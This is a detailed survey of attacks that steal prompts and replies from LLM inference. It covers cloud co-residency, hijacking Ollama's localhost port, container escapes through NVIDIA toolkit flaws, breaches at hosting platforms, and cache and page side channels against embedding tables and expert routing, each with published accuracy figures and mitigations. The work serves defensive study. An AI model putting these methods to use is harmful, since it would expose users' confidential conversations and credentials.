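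Fewer servers offer GPU instances, so H is smaller, which helps the attacker. But GPU instances are also larger and more expensive, so each server has room for fewer neighbours and each attempt costs more. Ristenpart and colleagues never saw two of EC2's largest instances share a machine. If the clinic's server has only four GPUs and the clinic rents them all, no neighbour can rent one there. On an eight-GPU server, up to four other customers could each rent one.

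*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes how customers without special rights can identify a rented GPU, to check that they received the hardware they paid for. The method measures the pattern of delays between the GPU's processing units and regions of its memory, which remained almost unchanged during six hours at full load. An attacker could presumably use this method to avoid testing the same GPU twice, but the pattern doesn't reveal who is using the GPU next to it.

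An attacker can also rent space on the victim's server much more easily than on the victim's GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), on NVIDIA's technology for keeping data on a GPU secret from the cloud provider, reports that a typical deployment gives a whole physical GPU to one virtual machine. An attacker on another virtual machine then can't use attacks that require sharing the GPU's caches, although attacks through the server's memory may remain possible. Other arrangements let several customers use one GPU.

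An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the customer can configure, for instance to run a neural network. If two customers' circuits occupied the same chip, one could pick up small voltage changes caused by the other. In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) used such measurements to reconstruct colour images that a victim's network was processing. They ran the attack on a small development board with only the network's first layer, and some of the detail in the images came from the attacker's own model, which filled in colour.

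Etim and colleagues assume that attacker and victim share an FPGA, but they concede that Amazon still gives each FPGA to a single tenant at a time, including in its current F2 service. Amazon's customers are therefore not exposed to the attack as described. Etim and colleagues justify the work by pointing to research systems that already share FPGAs and to providers' interest in using the chips more fully. Both are reasons to study the risk before providers sell shared FPGAs.

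### Renting the whole server

A dedicated host is a physical server that the provider reserves for one customer. No other customer's instance can run on it, so the formula no longer applies. Shao and colleagues estimated the cost for a service that handles 30 million short requests a year. On Amazon's cloud, the serverless version would cost about $17 a month and the cheapest dedicated host $323. On Azure, they would cost $33 and $444.

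These prices are for servers without GPUs, and the comparison is with a service that pays only while it handles requests. The clinic already rents four GPUs around the clock, so if its server has eight, reserving all of them might roughly double the hardware bill, far less than the 13-fold and 19-fold differences in Shao and colleagues' example. A dedicated host does not protect the clinic against a malicious program inside its own virtual machine or against another user of the same model service.

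Providers could reduce the risk without reserving whole servers. *Co-Location-Resistant Clouds* (Azar, Kamara and colleagues, 2014) proposes a formal model for designing placement algorithms that resist co-residency attacks while customers still share machines. Shao and colleagues' scheduler first tries servers that the customer already uses, then the server with the fewest different customers. In a simulation with 50 attackers, their success rate was 31% under this scheduler and 100% under one modelled on Cloud Run's. With five attackers, the rates were 6% and 50%. But the clinic can't choose its provider's scheduler, and even a 6% success rate leaves a risk that a dedicated host rules out.

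### Getting onto a personal device

On a laptop, any program the owner runs shares the processor and main memory with the model, and often the GPU. The attacker doesn't have to search a data centre for the victim's machine, and a malicious program can check whether Ollama is running by trying its default port. The difficulty is getting someone with valuable prompts to run that program.

Through an app store, an attacker can reach many users, but the program has to pass a review. Gao and colleagues expect their spying program to pass, and a reviewer looking for stolen files or suspicious network traffic might indeed find little wrong with a program that measures its own memory accesses. The document converter on the doctor's laptop could have come from an app store or from an ordinary download that nobody reviewed.

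Plugins are small programs that extend an editor or a browser. Many update automatically, so if a developer sells a plugin or loses control of their account, a plugin that was harmless when installed can become malicious without any further action by the user.

An attacker can use package dependencies to reach people who would never knowingly install the attacker's software. Programmers build applications from published packages, which rely on other packages, and some installation tools run a package's code as soon as they install it. The doctor may never have used such a tool, but the developers of the notes application probably have. Hostile code in one of their packages can reach the laptop inside a program the clinic trusts.

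A web page can run code without any installation, but it runs under tighter restrictions than an ordinary program. The browser doesn't let it freely open files or load the system's software libraries, so it can't map the shared library code that Weiss and colleagues' attack needs. From a web page, Gao and colleagues' attack would have to rely on the operating system merging identical blocks of memory. A page can still compete with the model for hardware, although browsers limit the precision of their clocks to make timing attacks harder. The attack normally ends when the user closes the page.

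## What a local process or tenant can do without a side channel

The document converter on the doctor's laptop may have easier ways to get the clinic's conversations than timing the processor's cache. The strongest objection to local threat models is that these easier ways make side channels irrelevant. It has three premises:

1. The attacker's program already runs on the victim's machine.
2. A program on that machine can read the user's files, logs and screen.
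3. The conversation appears in at least one of those places.

If all three premises are true, a side channel gives the attacker only a less accurate copy of text that the program could have read directly. Every local threat model assumes the first. The second depends on the operating system and how the program runs, and the third depends on the application that sends the prompts.

### What different programs may read

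The table shows the usual defaults. Users can grant more access, and administrators can restrict it.

| Where the hostile program runs | What it may read |
|---|---|
| Same account, Windows | The user's files, the screen, and the memory of most other programs under that account |
| Same account, macOS | Many of the user's files, but macOS asks the user before a program opens the Documents folder or records the screen, and normally blocks access to other programs' memory |
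| Same account, Linux | The user's files; the screen on older desktops, while newer ones ask first; other programs' memory on some distributions |
| Another account, any of the three | Files that their owner or the system has opened to everyone, but not the other user's private files, memory or screen |
| Phone app, Android | Its own files, plus photos and documents that the user shares; the screen only if the user agrees |
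| Phone app, iOS | Its own files and items that the user picks; another app's screen only if the user starts a broadcast |
| Container | Its own files and any folders that the user has connected to it |
| Browser page | Its own site's stored data and files that the user picks; the screen only if the user chooses to share it |

On Windows, the second premise is close to true for a program running under the doctor's own account. The converter could open the notes application's saved files or take a screenshot whenever a letter is on the screen. On macOS, it would have to ask the user for permission. A request for access to the Documents folder would seem reasonable from a document converter, but a request to record the screen would look odd. In the last five rows, the premise is false unless the user grants extra permissions or the attacker exploits a flaw.

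The third premise fails for some applications. A chat program usually saves its history, but software that calls a model in the background may keep neither the prompt nor the reply. Ollama doesn't need to store conversations, because the application resends the earlier messages with each request. On Linux, Ollama's standard installer also runs the server under a separate account, so a program under the doctor's account can't read the server's memory. An attacker under the doctor's account can often still obtain the prompts by changing the notes application's settings to send them somewhere else.

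The objection is therefore strong against Weiss and colleagues' editor plugin, one of the usual examples. The plugin normally runs under its victim's account, and on Windows or Linux it could often read the conversation from a file. A side channel might still help it avoid notice. Gao and colleagues make this argument about their app-store program, but it depends on security software watching files and screenshots more closely than memory timing.

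A side channel gives an attacker new access when the hostile program runs under a different account from the victim's, in a sandbox or in a container. The clinic's shared workstation is the clearest case, because one doctor's account can't open another doctor's files. The same reasoning applies to phones, which strictly limit apps' access to each other. But Weiss and colleagues tested only a laptop and a desktop, so their results don't show that a phone app could carry out the attack.

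### The localhost interface

Other programs can also connect directly to a local model server. By default, Ollama listens on localhost at 127.0.0.1:11434 and doesn't require a password. The operating system doesn't check which account a local connection comes from, so a program running under another account can send prompts as easily as the notes application can.

Containers and browser pages have less access. A container normally has its own localhost, so it doesn't reach Ollama on the host unless the user connects the two networks. A browser page can try to contact Ollama's port, but by default Ollama refuses requests from outside websites.

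An attacker who can reach the port can use the model for free and learn which models are installed. The interface also returns a model's stored settings, including any system prompt the clinic saved with it. The attacker can keep the doctor waiting by sending many long requests or by asking for a different large model. The interface also accepts commands to delete or replace models, which threatens both the integrity of the clinic's letters and the availability of the service. An attacker can also use the interface for profiling before a side-channel attack.

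The interface does not give the attacker other people's conversations, because Ollama returns each reply only to the program that sent the request and has no command for reading someone else's prompt. However, a hostile program could occupy port 11434 before Ollama starts and pose as the server. The notes application would then send its prompts to the attacker, because nothing in the default set-up proves the server's identity. The doctor might notice that Ollama had failed to start, unless the attacker forwarded the requests to a real model.

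### Flaws in local model software

A flaw in the server can let a client do things the interface is meant to prevent. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues reported a flaw in llama.cpp that let one logged-in client restore another's saved conversation. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, report ten more flaws in llama.cpp. They looked at three places where data passes into code that manages memory by hand: the connection to Android apps, the web server, and the reader for model files.

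The most serious server flaws involve an option that unloads the model after a period without requests. One part of the server could free the model's memory while another was still handling a request that needed it. An attacker could then fill the freed memory with their own data and have the server treat it as part of the model. Tokarev and Itach succeeded in roughly one attempt in 100 on Linux and expect the attack to be much harder on macOS. They did not get as far as running their own code in the server, which would have required finding where its libraries were in memory and building a convincing substitute for the model's vocabulary.

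The attack works only if the idle option is on and the server accepts the attacker's requests. llama.cpp's server listens on localhost by default, so an operator has to choose to expose it, but Tokarev and Itach describe it as typically open to the whole network without a login. A local process can send requests in either case. If the attack succeeded, a program running under another account could act with the server's permissions and read its memory, including other users' prompts.

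On Android, Tokarev and Itach ran code inside an app that used an old llama.cpp sample. The app freed the model when the user left the chat, even if another part of the app was still using it. The attacker had to influence the text that the app processed, for instance by supplying a document, but didn't need permission to open the app's files. The attack reused code already loaded in the app, which ran with the app's permissions and could read its private data. A flaw in the model software can therefore expose a conversation that the phone's sandbox would otherwise protect.

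Tokarev and Itach began reporting flaws in July 2025, and the project closed several of the reports without a fix. The developers removed the old Android sample in December 2025, but Tokarev and Itach consider its replacement only partly fixed. When they checked again on 1 June 2026, five of the ten flaws were still unpatched, including both server flaws. They have since published their own patches. They recommend that operators who have not installed a fix leave the idle option off on any server that accepts requests from untrusted programs.

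Cyera found "Bleeding Llama" (CVE-2026-7482), which it describes as a critical memory leak in Ollama that an attacker can trigger without logging in. Such a leak is dangerous because a model server's memory can contain recent prompts, which the normal interface never returns to another program.

### From a container to the host

A cloud tenant can also look for a software flaw. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, set out to learn whether customers sharing a GPU could reach each other's models, prompts or datasets. They put that work aside after finding an easier route through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to NVIDIA GPUs.

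The toolkit prepares each container on the host, with the host's privileges, and according to Wiz it does this before all the container's restrictions are in force. In the first flaw, CVE-2024-0132, the toolkit checked where certain files were and used those locations a moment later. Between those two steps, a malicious container image (the package of files from which a container starts) could change what a location pointed to. The toolkit would then give the container access to the host's entire file system.

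That access was read-only, but the attacker could still tell the program that manages the host's containers to start a container with full privileges. The flaw also affected gVisor, a Google tool that isolates containers more strongly, although taking over the host from there was sometimes harder. Machines that use the Container Device Interface, a different method of connecting containers to hardware, are not affected, according to NVIDIA's entry in OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0132*.

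Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a second flaw, CVE-2025-23266. A privileged helper program on the host accepted settings from the container image, including one that could make it load the attacker's code. NVIDIA's advisory, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025), lists information disclosure, data tampering and denial of service among the possible results. On 18 July 2025, three days after NVIDIA's bulletin, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*. That entry doesn't show whether attackers later exploited the flaw on machines without the update.

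| Toolkit flaw | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can reach | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | A malicious image on a host with version 1.16.1 or earlier | The host's files, then the whole host; at some providers, a cluster shared by several customers | Version 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | A way round the first fix | The same | Version 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | A malicious image on a host with version 1.17.7 or earlier | The whole host, with other customers' data and models | Version 1.17.8, or switching off the helper |

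These attacks require only that the host run the attacker's image. Many model-hosting services offer to run customers' images as their product. On a personal workstation, the attacker has to persuade the owner to download and run the image, and would then control the whole machine, including other users' accounts.

If a neighbour escapes from a container inside their own virtual machine, the "host" they take over is only that virtual machine. They would still need a flaw in the hypervisor to reach the clinic's virtual machine. Wiz recommends a strong boundary of this kind because it thinks containers should not be the only isolation between customers. But if the clinic runs an untrusted image inside its own virtual machine, a toolkit flaw could expose everything there.

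### Breaches at model-hosting platforms

Wiz also tested live hosting platforms, starting with Hugging Face, where people publish and run models. Wiz uploaded a model in the pickle format, which can contain code that runs when the software loads the file. Hugging Face scanned such files and marked dangerous ones, but it still ran them. From inside the model's container, Wiz obtained the cloud credentials of the underlying server and used them to read secrets in the cluster. An attacker could have used these secrets to reach other customers' models.

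In Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting applications, running applications were well isolated, but during a build Wiz could read and overwrite other customers' images in a shared store. An attacker could have used this to place malicious code in those customers' applications. Wiz recommended blocking containers from accessing the server's credentials and requiring a login for the store. Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues related to the attack and further separated the areas where models run. It continued to accept pickle files because many researchers still used them, while promoting Safetensors, a format it considers a secure alternative.

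The first breach at Replicate, another hosting platform, did not require a container escape. According to the company's own account, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024), the breach was possible only because a customer's model had low-level access to a network it shared with a trusted Replicate program, and that program's traffic was unencrypted. Replicate knew the traffic was unencrypted but thought the containers' network isolation gave it time to add encryption.

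According to Wiz, quoted by The Hacker News (2024), an attacker could have reached the prompts and results of all Replicate's customers. Replicate removed the network access on 2 February 2024, less than a day after consulting Wiz, and has encrypted internal traffic from model containers since 20 February. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Either change would have prevented this attack, but making both also protects customers if one safeguard later fails.

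Wiz later got into Replicate again through CVE-2024-0132, as *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes. The researchers uploaded a malicious model, escaped from its container and found the password to a central queue that carried all customers' prompts and results, which an attacker could also have interfered with. At DigitalOcean's Paperspace, the researchers used the same flaw to get credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, which held customers' secrets, source code and models. They worked with both companies to fix the problems.

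In these breaches, one malicious model on any suitable server was enough to reach a system that served many customers. The attacker did not need to share a server with a chosen victim, so the placement odds that limit a side-channel attacker mattered little. The attacker also obtained the exact text instead of an estimate. Wiz sells security products and has an interest in publicising such risks, but Replicate and Hugging Face both confirmed flaws and changed their systems.

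An attacker may not need to run anything on the platform first. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* reports a flaw in Google's software development kit for Vertex AI, its model-hosting service. The kit used predictable names for storage areas and didn't check who owned them, so an attacker with a separate Google Cloud project could intercept a victim's model upload and replace the file. The attacker's code then ran where the victim's model should have run. Google has fixed the flaw.

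### When the host itself is hostile

An attacker who controls the host can normally read the memory of every virtual machine on it. A confidential virtual machine is a trusted execution environment designed to prevent this. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and keeps the key from the host. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Before sending any data, the customer can request attestation, a hardware-signed report that identifies the software running inside.

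A model that runs on a GPU needs protection there too. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites NVIDIA as saying that its H100 GPU protects data and applications during use, and notes that Google Cloud offers the H100 with TDX. Together, the confidential virtual machine protects the clinic's text during tokenization, the GPU protects the weights and KV cache, and encryption protects the data that passes between the virtual machine and the GPU.

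The host still decides when the virtual machine runs, which physical memory it receives and how quickly it can read from disk, so it can stop the service at any time. AMD does not claim that SEV-SNP blocks side channels through the processor's caches or prevents an attacker from identifying software by its memory accesses. AMD and Intel both rely partly on programmers to write sensitive code so that its memory accesses don't depend on secrets. NVIDIA removes one source of leakage by switching off the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode, but its threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

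Intel TDX includes some protection against single-stepping, in which the host interrupts the virtual machine after every instruction to watch it more closely. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) notes that published attacks have bypassed this protection. The assessment also found that version 1.5 of TDX added 34,862 lines of code to firmware that customers have to trust. More code can contain more mistakes, so customers need to know which firmware version a machine runs, as well as whether it uses TDX.

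Ordinary tokenizers don't follow the programming advice, since the table entries they read depend on the user's words. *OTRO* (2026) describes an attack called TDXRay that exploits this from the host. The attacker controls access to the virtual machine's memory pages and uses a cache side channel to see which 64-byte block the tokenizer reads. After sending some prompts to learn where the entries are, the attacker can reconstruct other users' prompts with over 90% similarity, even though the memory stays encrypted. Accepting requests only from trusted users would make it harder for the attacker to learn where the entries are.

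### SparSEEty and its assumptions

*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a hostile host. The attacker controls the hypervisor beneath an Intel TDX virtual machine but has no physical access to the server and can't send prompts to the model. The attacker also has a copy of the model's weights, which is realistic if the victim uses a public model. The model has to run on the CPU, with software that saves work by skipping inactive neurons.

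A neuron is a small unit inside one of the model's layers. For many tokens its output is zero, so the software can skip the weights that would multiply that output. The weights it reads therefore depend on the text. In Llama 2 7B, each neuron's weights for this step take up 8 KB, or two ordinary memory pages. The host can block a page and wait for the virtual machine to request it. The request reveals that the neuron was active, but not the page's encrypted contents.

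To find the right pages, Jo and colleagues watch the virtual machine load the model from a disk that the host provides. They then monitor up to 100 neurons in the first layer. Fifteen yes-or-no observations allow 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns, in theory just enough to distinguish a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. In practice, different tokens can produce the same pattern, so the attacker runs a copy of the model to rank the possible next tokens by probability. The attacker then takes the first token v for which

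B(v) = B(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the victim's token and B is the pattern of active and inactive neurons. The attacker repeats this for each token, using the text recovered so far to predict the next one.

With 100 neurons, the reconstructed prompts and replies scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of matching word sequences where 1 is a perfect match. Monitoring slowed the model by 3.7% to 7.2%, compared with 33% to 114% when Jo and colleagues monitored every neuron in the first layer. With fewer neurons, some errors changed details that a reader couldn't correct from context. In one example with 40 neurons, the year 1984 became 2001. A similar error in a patient's record could make the stolen text misleading even if nearly every word was right.

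Jo and colleagues tested the attack on five models, most with about seven billion parameters, running on PowerInfer, a serving program that exploits inactive neurons. For two of the models, they had to set the smallest half of the values to zero to make enough neurons inactive. The attack still worked when the victim had privately adjusted a public model, although it needed more neurons. Where the computation ran mattered more. When the most active half of the neurons ran on a GPU, where the host could not observe them, accuracy stayed perfect for three models but fell to 0.90 for a fourth and to 0.03 for OPT-6.7B.

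Running the whole model on GPUs or no longer skipping inactive neurons would defeat the attack, but the second option could make the model up to twice as slow. Operators could also shuffle the weights within an encrypted model file so that the host can't tell which page belongs to which neuron. Jo and colleagues warn that an attacker who can send prompts could still work out the arrangement if it stays fixed.

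A co-tenant with only an ordinary virtual machine can't carry out the SparSEEty or TDXRay attacks, because both need control of the host. The tenant would first have to take over the host through a software flaw. Even then, SparSEEty would not work against the clinic's rented server, where vLLM runs the model's layers on four GPUs. TDXRay is the more relevant threat there, since tokenization still happens on the CPU.

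## Shared libraries and model files in memory

The operating system may let two programs read the same memory page, although an ordinary program can't block another program's pages as a hostile host can. On the clinic's laptop, the document converter and Ollama can share pages of library code and sometimes pages of the model. Shared code mostly reveals when the model is working, but shared model pages can reveal the words it is processing.

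### One copy for many programs

Reading from memory is much faster than reading from disk, so the operating system keeps recently used parts of files in memory, in an area called the page cache. A program can map a file, which makes the file's contents appear at addresses in the program's own memory. If ten programs map the same 5 GB file, they share one copy in the page cache and use 5 GB in total instead of 50. If one program tries to change a page, the system normally gives it a private copy of that page first.

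A dynamically linked program's own file contains only a reference to each library, and the system maps the library's file into memory when the program starts. Many model servers map their weights too, because this avoids copying several gigabytes at start-up.

The programs must map the same file, not just files with identical contents. If the attacker downloads another copy of a public model, the system treats it as a separate file and keeps it in separate pages, so the attacker has to open the copy that the victim's server uses.

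### Flush+Reload

In 2014, Yuval Yarom and Katrina Falkner published Flush+Reload, which turns a shared page into a signal. Processors move data into their caches in small blocks called cache lines, usually of 64 bytes. The attacker chooses a line in the shared page and repeats three steps:

1. Flush the line from every cache, which Intel and AMD processors let any program do.
2. Wait while the victim runs.
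3. Reload the line and time how long this takes.

A fast reload means the line is back in the cache, so the victim has probably used it. In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) measured about 100 clock cycles for a line in the cache and 370 for one fetched from main memory.

The attacker and victim must share the same physical memory because the victim's activity would never bring the attacker's private copy back into the cache. Gao and colleagues point out that the attack also works between cores, and even between two processors in one machine.

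A fast reload can be a false hit, because processors also fetch data that they predict a program will need. On a recent Intel processor, Gao and colleagues' first version recorded more than 5.6 million false hits per second, and they had to redesign it to make it usable.

### Code pages and data pages

An attacker can use shared code to learn which function the victim runs and when, but rarely which word it outputs, because the function that turns token numbers into text runs much the same instructions for "cancer" as for "cold". Weiss and colleagues use shared code only to detect that the model server is converting a token, and need a different cache technique to learn which token.

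Programs that use the same library share the memory pages that hold its code and any fixed tables in its file, such as those in some fast versions of AES. A table that the library builds after the program starts is private to that process. Both llama.cpp and Hugging Face's tokenizer library build the table that maps token numbers to text after the program starts, so processes don't share it.

Model weights come from a file, so another program may be able to reach them. There are three possible ways:

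- **A mapped model file.** The server maps the file instead of copying it, and the attacker has permission to open it.
- **Page deduplication.** The host searches memory for pages with identical contents and merges them into one, even if they came from different files.
- **Unified CPU/GPU memory.** NVIDIA's software can give the CPU and GPU a common set of addresses, which may bring model data into memory that the CPU caches. The attacker's process still needs a way to map that data.

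Library code is therefore shared by default on ordinary systems, while shared weights require a particular way of loading the model or managing memory.

### Reading a conversation from the embedding table

Gao and colleagues' spy program maps the model file and uses Flush+Reload on every row of the embedding table. The file format is public, so the program can work out where each token's row is in the file. If row 5,000 returns to the cache, the model has probably just processed token 5,000.

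Output tokens go through the same lookup, so the attacker can observe both prompts and replies. During decoding, the rows appear one at a time at regular intervals, which reveals their order. During prefill, the software looks up the whole prompt in one burst, so the attacker gets the tokens without their order. A prompt of 24 different tokens has 24!, or about 6 × 10²³, possible arrangements.

Gao and colleagues use two language models to reconstruct the text. The first can learn to remove extra tokens from the reply and fill gaps because genuine hits come at regular intervals, while false ones come at random times. The second arranges the prompt's tokens into sentences, using the reconstructed reply as context. Both models learn from artificial traces, so the attacker doesn't have to profile the victim's server.

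Across five victim models and five datasets, the average edit distance was 5.2% for outputs and 17.3% for inputs. Edit distance is the share of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to obtain the original. The input figure depends heavily on prompt length. The prompts averaged only 24 tokens, and on a dataset with prompts of about 200 tokens, the edit distance rose to 66–68%. The doctor's consultation notes would usually be at least that long, so an attacker would probably get a much more accurate copy of the referral letter than of the notes.

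Gao and colleagues also report that 99.9% of the input reconstructions were close enough in meaning to the original to count as successful, using a threshold based on a survey of 100 people. This test is lenient, since the second model still succeeded 95.8% of the time when it had to guess the prompt from the reply alone, without the prompt's cache measurements. The cache measurements made a clearer difference to the wording, reducing the edit distance from 44.8% to 23.8% in that comparison.

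The attack ran on desktop computers with recent Intel processors and Ubuntu Linux. This supports the claim that an ordinary process can eavesdrop on a model under those conditions. It doesn't show that an app from Microsoft's store could do so on Windows, and stricter limits on phone apps would be a further obstacle.

### Watching a few tokens instead of all of them

Adiletta and Sunar apply Flush+Reload to the same embedding table but watch only part of the vocabulary. Their program checks the chosen rows in turn. A language model reads so much data that it soon pushes any particular row out of the cache, so a longer list makes the program more likely to return to a row too late to detect its use, while a shorter list covers fewer tokens. A list of about 200 tokens worked best in their tests. The program also missed about 5% of tokens for every 0.1 milliseconds it paused to record a hit.

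Adiletta and Sunar tested two kinds of secret. The first was an API key, a password that lets one program use another's service. A user pasted the key into a prompt, and the model repeated it in the code it wrote. These keys consist of random hexadecimal digits, which the tokenizer splits into a limited range of tokens, so a short list of tokens can cover much of a key. They report recovering 80% to 90% of a key from one observation.

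Recovering the whole key was much harder than recovering most of it. With 200 watched tokens, the attacker recovered 80% of the key in one interaction but needed 18 to recover all of it. With 400 tokens, 80% took 2 interactions and the whole key took 9. The attacker changed the list of watched tokens between interactions to find the missing pieces, which works only if the same key keeps appearing. A partial key can still be useful. If 6 of its 32 digits are missing and the attacker knows where they belong, 16⁶ (about 17 million) possibilities remain, which the attacker can feasibly search only if the service allows that many attempts.

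The attack recovered up to 40% of the tokens in a reply written in ordinary English. This figure probably overstates the loss of privacy, because the program monitored the most frequent words in film dialogue, mainly ones such as "and", "the" and "to". Names, illnesses and drug doses are less likely to be among them.

Gao and colleagues recovered far more even though they watched every token. The more likely reason is better measurement, perhaps because they divided the rows among several threads. Their language models don't explain most of the gap, since leaving out the model that cleans up replies reduced character-level accuracy by only 10.3 percentage points in one test. However, the two teams used different processors, and no direct comparison separates the causes.

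The cause of the leak in *Spill The Beans* is also uncertain. Adiletta and Sunar ran llama.cpp with an NVIDIA GPU and expected the embedding table to be in the GPU's memory. They could still recover tokens through the CPU's caches, so they "suspect" that unified memory kept a synchronised copy on the CPU side. But llama.cpp may instead have done the lookup on the CPU, reading rows from the mapped model file that the attacker was also watching, which would explain the same observations. Their attack would then have the same requirements as Gao and colleagues', and turning off unified memory wouldn't stop it.

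Weiss and colleagues list unified memory in a non-default configuration as a requirement of *Spill The Beans*. If the lookup ran on the CPU, the attack applies more widely than their comparison suggests.

### Whether the CPU does the lookup

A separate GPU reads the embedding table from its own memory, so the lookup leaves no trace in the CPU's caches. Gao and colleagues consider CPU lookup the default in mainstream software for local models. Weiss and colleagues disagree. They say that models commonly fit entirely in GPU memory, and that the embedding table then stays there too and the leak disappears. If they are right, the attack would fail on many well-equipped personal computers.

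Gao and colleagues tested ten programs for running models locally, each with its default settings. All ten leaked when the model ran on the CPU. With a GPU, nine still leaked, including llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio. The attack failed only against Hugging Face's Transformers library, which did the lookup on the GPU. These results favour Gao and colleagues, but their table doesn't give the share of each model that was on the GPU, so the table alone can't show what happens when the whole model fits on the GPU.

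The source code of llama.cpp shows that versions from 2025 keep the input embedding table in ordinary memory even when the user sends every layer to the GPU, because a GPU would hardly speed up such a simple lookup. Weiss and colleagues' statement therefore fits Transformers but not those versions of llama.cpp. Later versions could change this. The program's start-up log lists how much of the model is in each device's memory, so owners can check their own installations.

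Ollama on the clinic's laptop relies on llama.cpp, so its embedding lookup is likely to leave traces in the CPU's caches. On the rented server, vLLM keeps the embedding table on the GPUs, so Gao and colleagues' attack would probably fail there even if the attacker could open the model file.

### How mixture-of-experts models leak

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router decides which few subnetworks, called experts, process each token. It scores every expert on the basis of the token and its context, and picks the k experts with the highest scores. Let Sᵢₜ be 1 if the router sends token t to expert i, and 0 otherwise. In prefill, the software groups the prompt's N tokens by expert, so an observer can learn only how many tokens each expert received:

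Lᵢ = Sᵢ₁ + Sᵢ₂ + … + Sᵢₙ, with n = N

Ding and colleagues call this the expert load. In decode, the model processes one token at a time, which exposes the exact set of experts chosen for each token. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, their main test model, chooses 6 of 64 experts in each of 26 layers, so a single layer has about 75 million possible combinations, far more than there are tokens in the vocabulary.

To test whether the choice of experts depends on meaning, Ding and colleagues compared prompts about different illnesses. The load on 353 of the 1,664 experts differed significantly between the common cold and haemophilia, but only 85 experts differed between liver cancer and colon cancer. The pattern was similar for output tokens, with 333 experts differing between "I" and a semicolon and 87 between the digits 1 and 2.

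They built four side channels to observe these choices, two for each kind of processor.

| Channel | What the attacker measures | What the attacker needs | Agreement with the true pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache occupancy (CPU) | How long each expert runs, from its use of the core's caches | The same core as the victim | Correlation of 0.901 with expert load |
| Pageout+Reload (CPU) | Which experts' pages the victim has brought back into memory | Shared expert pages, and a way to remove them from memory | 99.2% of chosen experts |
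| Performance counter (GPU) | How many GPU threads each expert uses | Access to the GPU's performance counters | Correlation of 0.993 with expert load |
| TLB Evict+Reload (GPU) | Which experts' addresses the GPU has recently translated | The same GPU, and the ability to read the experts' weights | 94.3% of chosen experts |

The cache occupancy channel depends on the experts running one after another on a single core. Each expert uses the core's caches in a recognisable way when it starts and when it finishes, and the time between these two points indicates how many tokens it processed. Software that spreads the work over several cores, as llama.cpp does, would break up this pattern.

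Pageout+Reload resembles Flush+Reload but works on whole pages in main memory. An expert is too large for the cache, so by the end of a pass the cache contains traces of only the last expert used. The attacker asks Linux to remove one page of each expert from memory, lets the model generate a token, and then times a read of each page. Pages from the experts the model just used are already back in memory, so reading them is faster. The attacker has to synchronize with the victim, since a late measurement would mix the experts of two tokens.

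On the GPU, the attacker can read the thread count for each expert directly from the performance counters, if the machine's settings allow it. The remaining channel uses the TLB, a small store of recent address translations. The attacker fills it with other addresses, waits for one token, and times a read from each expert's weights. Neighbouring experts share some TLB entries, so the attacker sometimes counts an unused expert as active.

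### What the 99.8% and 92.8% measure

Ding and colleagues used the expert load to correctly identify the illness, from a list of 116, in 99.8% of prompts. Random guessing would be right 0.86% of the time. But the prompts were short forms based on templates that the attacker already knew, with blanks for details such as age, blood type and illness. Most of the text hardly varied, so the few words that changed had a clear effect on the load.

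Freely written prompts were much harder for the attacker. Even with the expert load recorded directly from the model, which removes all side-channel noise, accuracy on DeepSeek-V2-Lite was 56.5% for short prompts and 68.8% for long ones. Accuracy was 95.4% when the prompts followed a template that the attacker hadn't trained on. The clinic would be most exposed if its software inserted patient details into a fixed form before sending them to the model.

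The attacker recovered 92.8% of reply tokens with Pageout+Reload and 82.5% with the corresponding GPU channel. Many wrong tokens were close in meaning to the right ones, such as "home" for "house", but one reconstructed answer dated a product to 1989 instead of 1999.

The attacker also needs suitable text to train the reconstruction program. A program trained on medical questions recovered 91.5% of the tokens in medical replies, while one trained on financial questions recovered 76.0%. A program trained on all three of the paper's datasets recovered 91.7%, so an attacker doesn't need to know the victim's profession. Collecting that much data took 193 hours, far longer than preparing to identify illnesses.

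Models with fewer experts leaked less. On TinyMixtral, which has four per layer, accuracy for illnesses fell to 47.3% in short templated prompts and 9.5% in short free text. Other people using the same model also interfered with the attack. With three competing workloads, Pageout+Reload identified 81.4% of the chosen experts instead of 99.2%. The measurements slowed the victim by 1.2% to 7.9%, depending on the channel, which a user might easily mistake for normal variation.

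Ding and colleagues extended the attack to a model that reads images as well as text. They used the expert load to infer facial attributes, such as glasses, with an average accuracy of 85.34%. They also identified the person in 25.0% of cases, choosing from 300 celebrities whose photographs the attacker already had.

### What "sharing the transformers library" means

Ding and colleagues give Hugging Face's transformers as an example of a library that attacker and victim share. Taken literally, this would mean they share code, which can't reveal which expert the router chose. All the experts in a layer run the same instructions and differ only in their weights, so a page of library code would return to memory whichever expert the model used.

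The attack as described removes "the first data memory page" of each expert. That page must contain weights, or at least data that belongs to one expert. The attack therefore assumes that both processes have the model's weights in the same physical pages, which is a much stronger assumption than sharing a library. Two programs can have the same version of transformers installed and still keep entirely separate weights.

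Two programs can share weights in memory if both map the same model file and use the weights directly from it. If the software converts the weights to another number format or copies them while loading, each process gets private pages. Ding and colleagues don't explain which arrangement they used. The same question applies to the GPU channel, because the attacker has to read the victim's expert weights, and separate processes normally have separate GPU memory.

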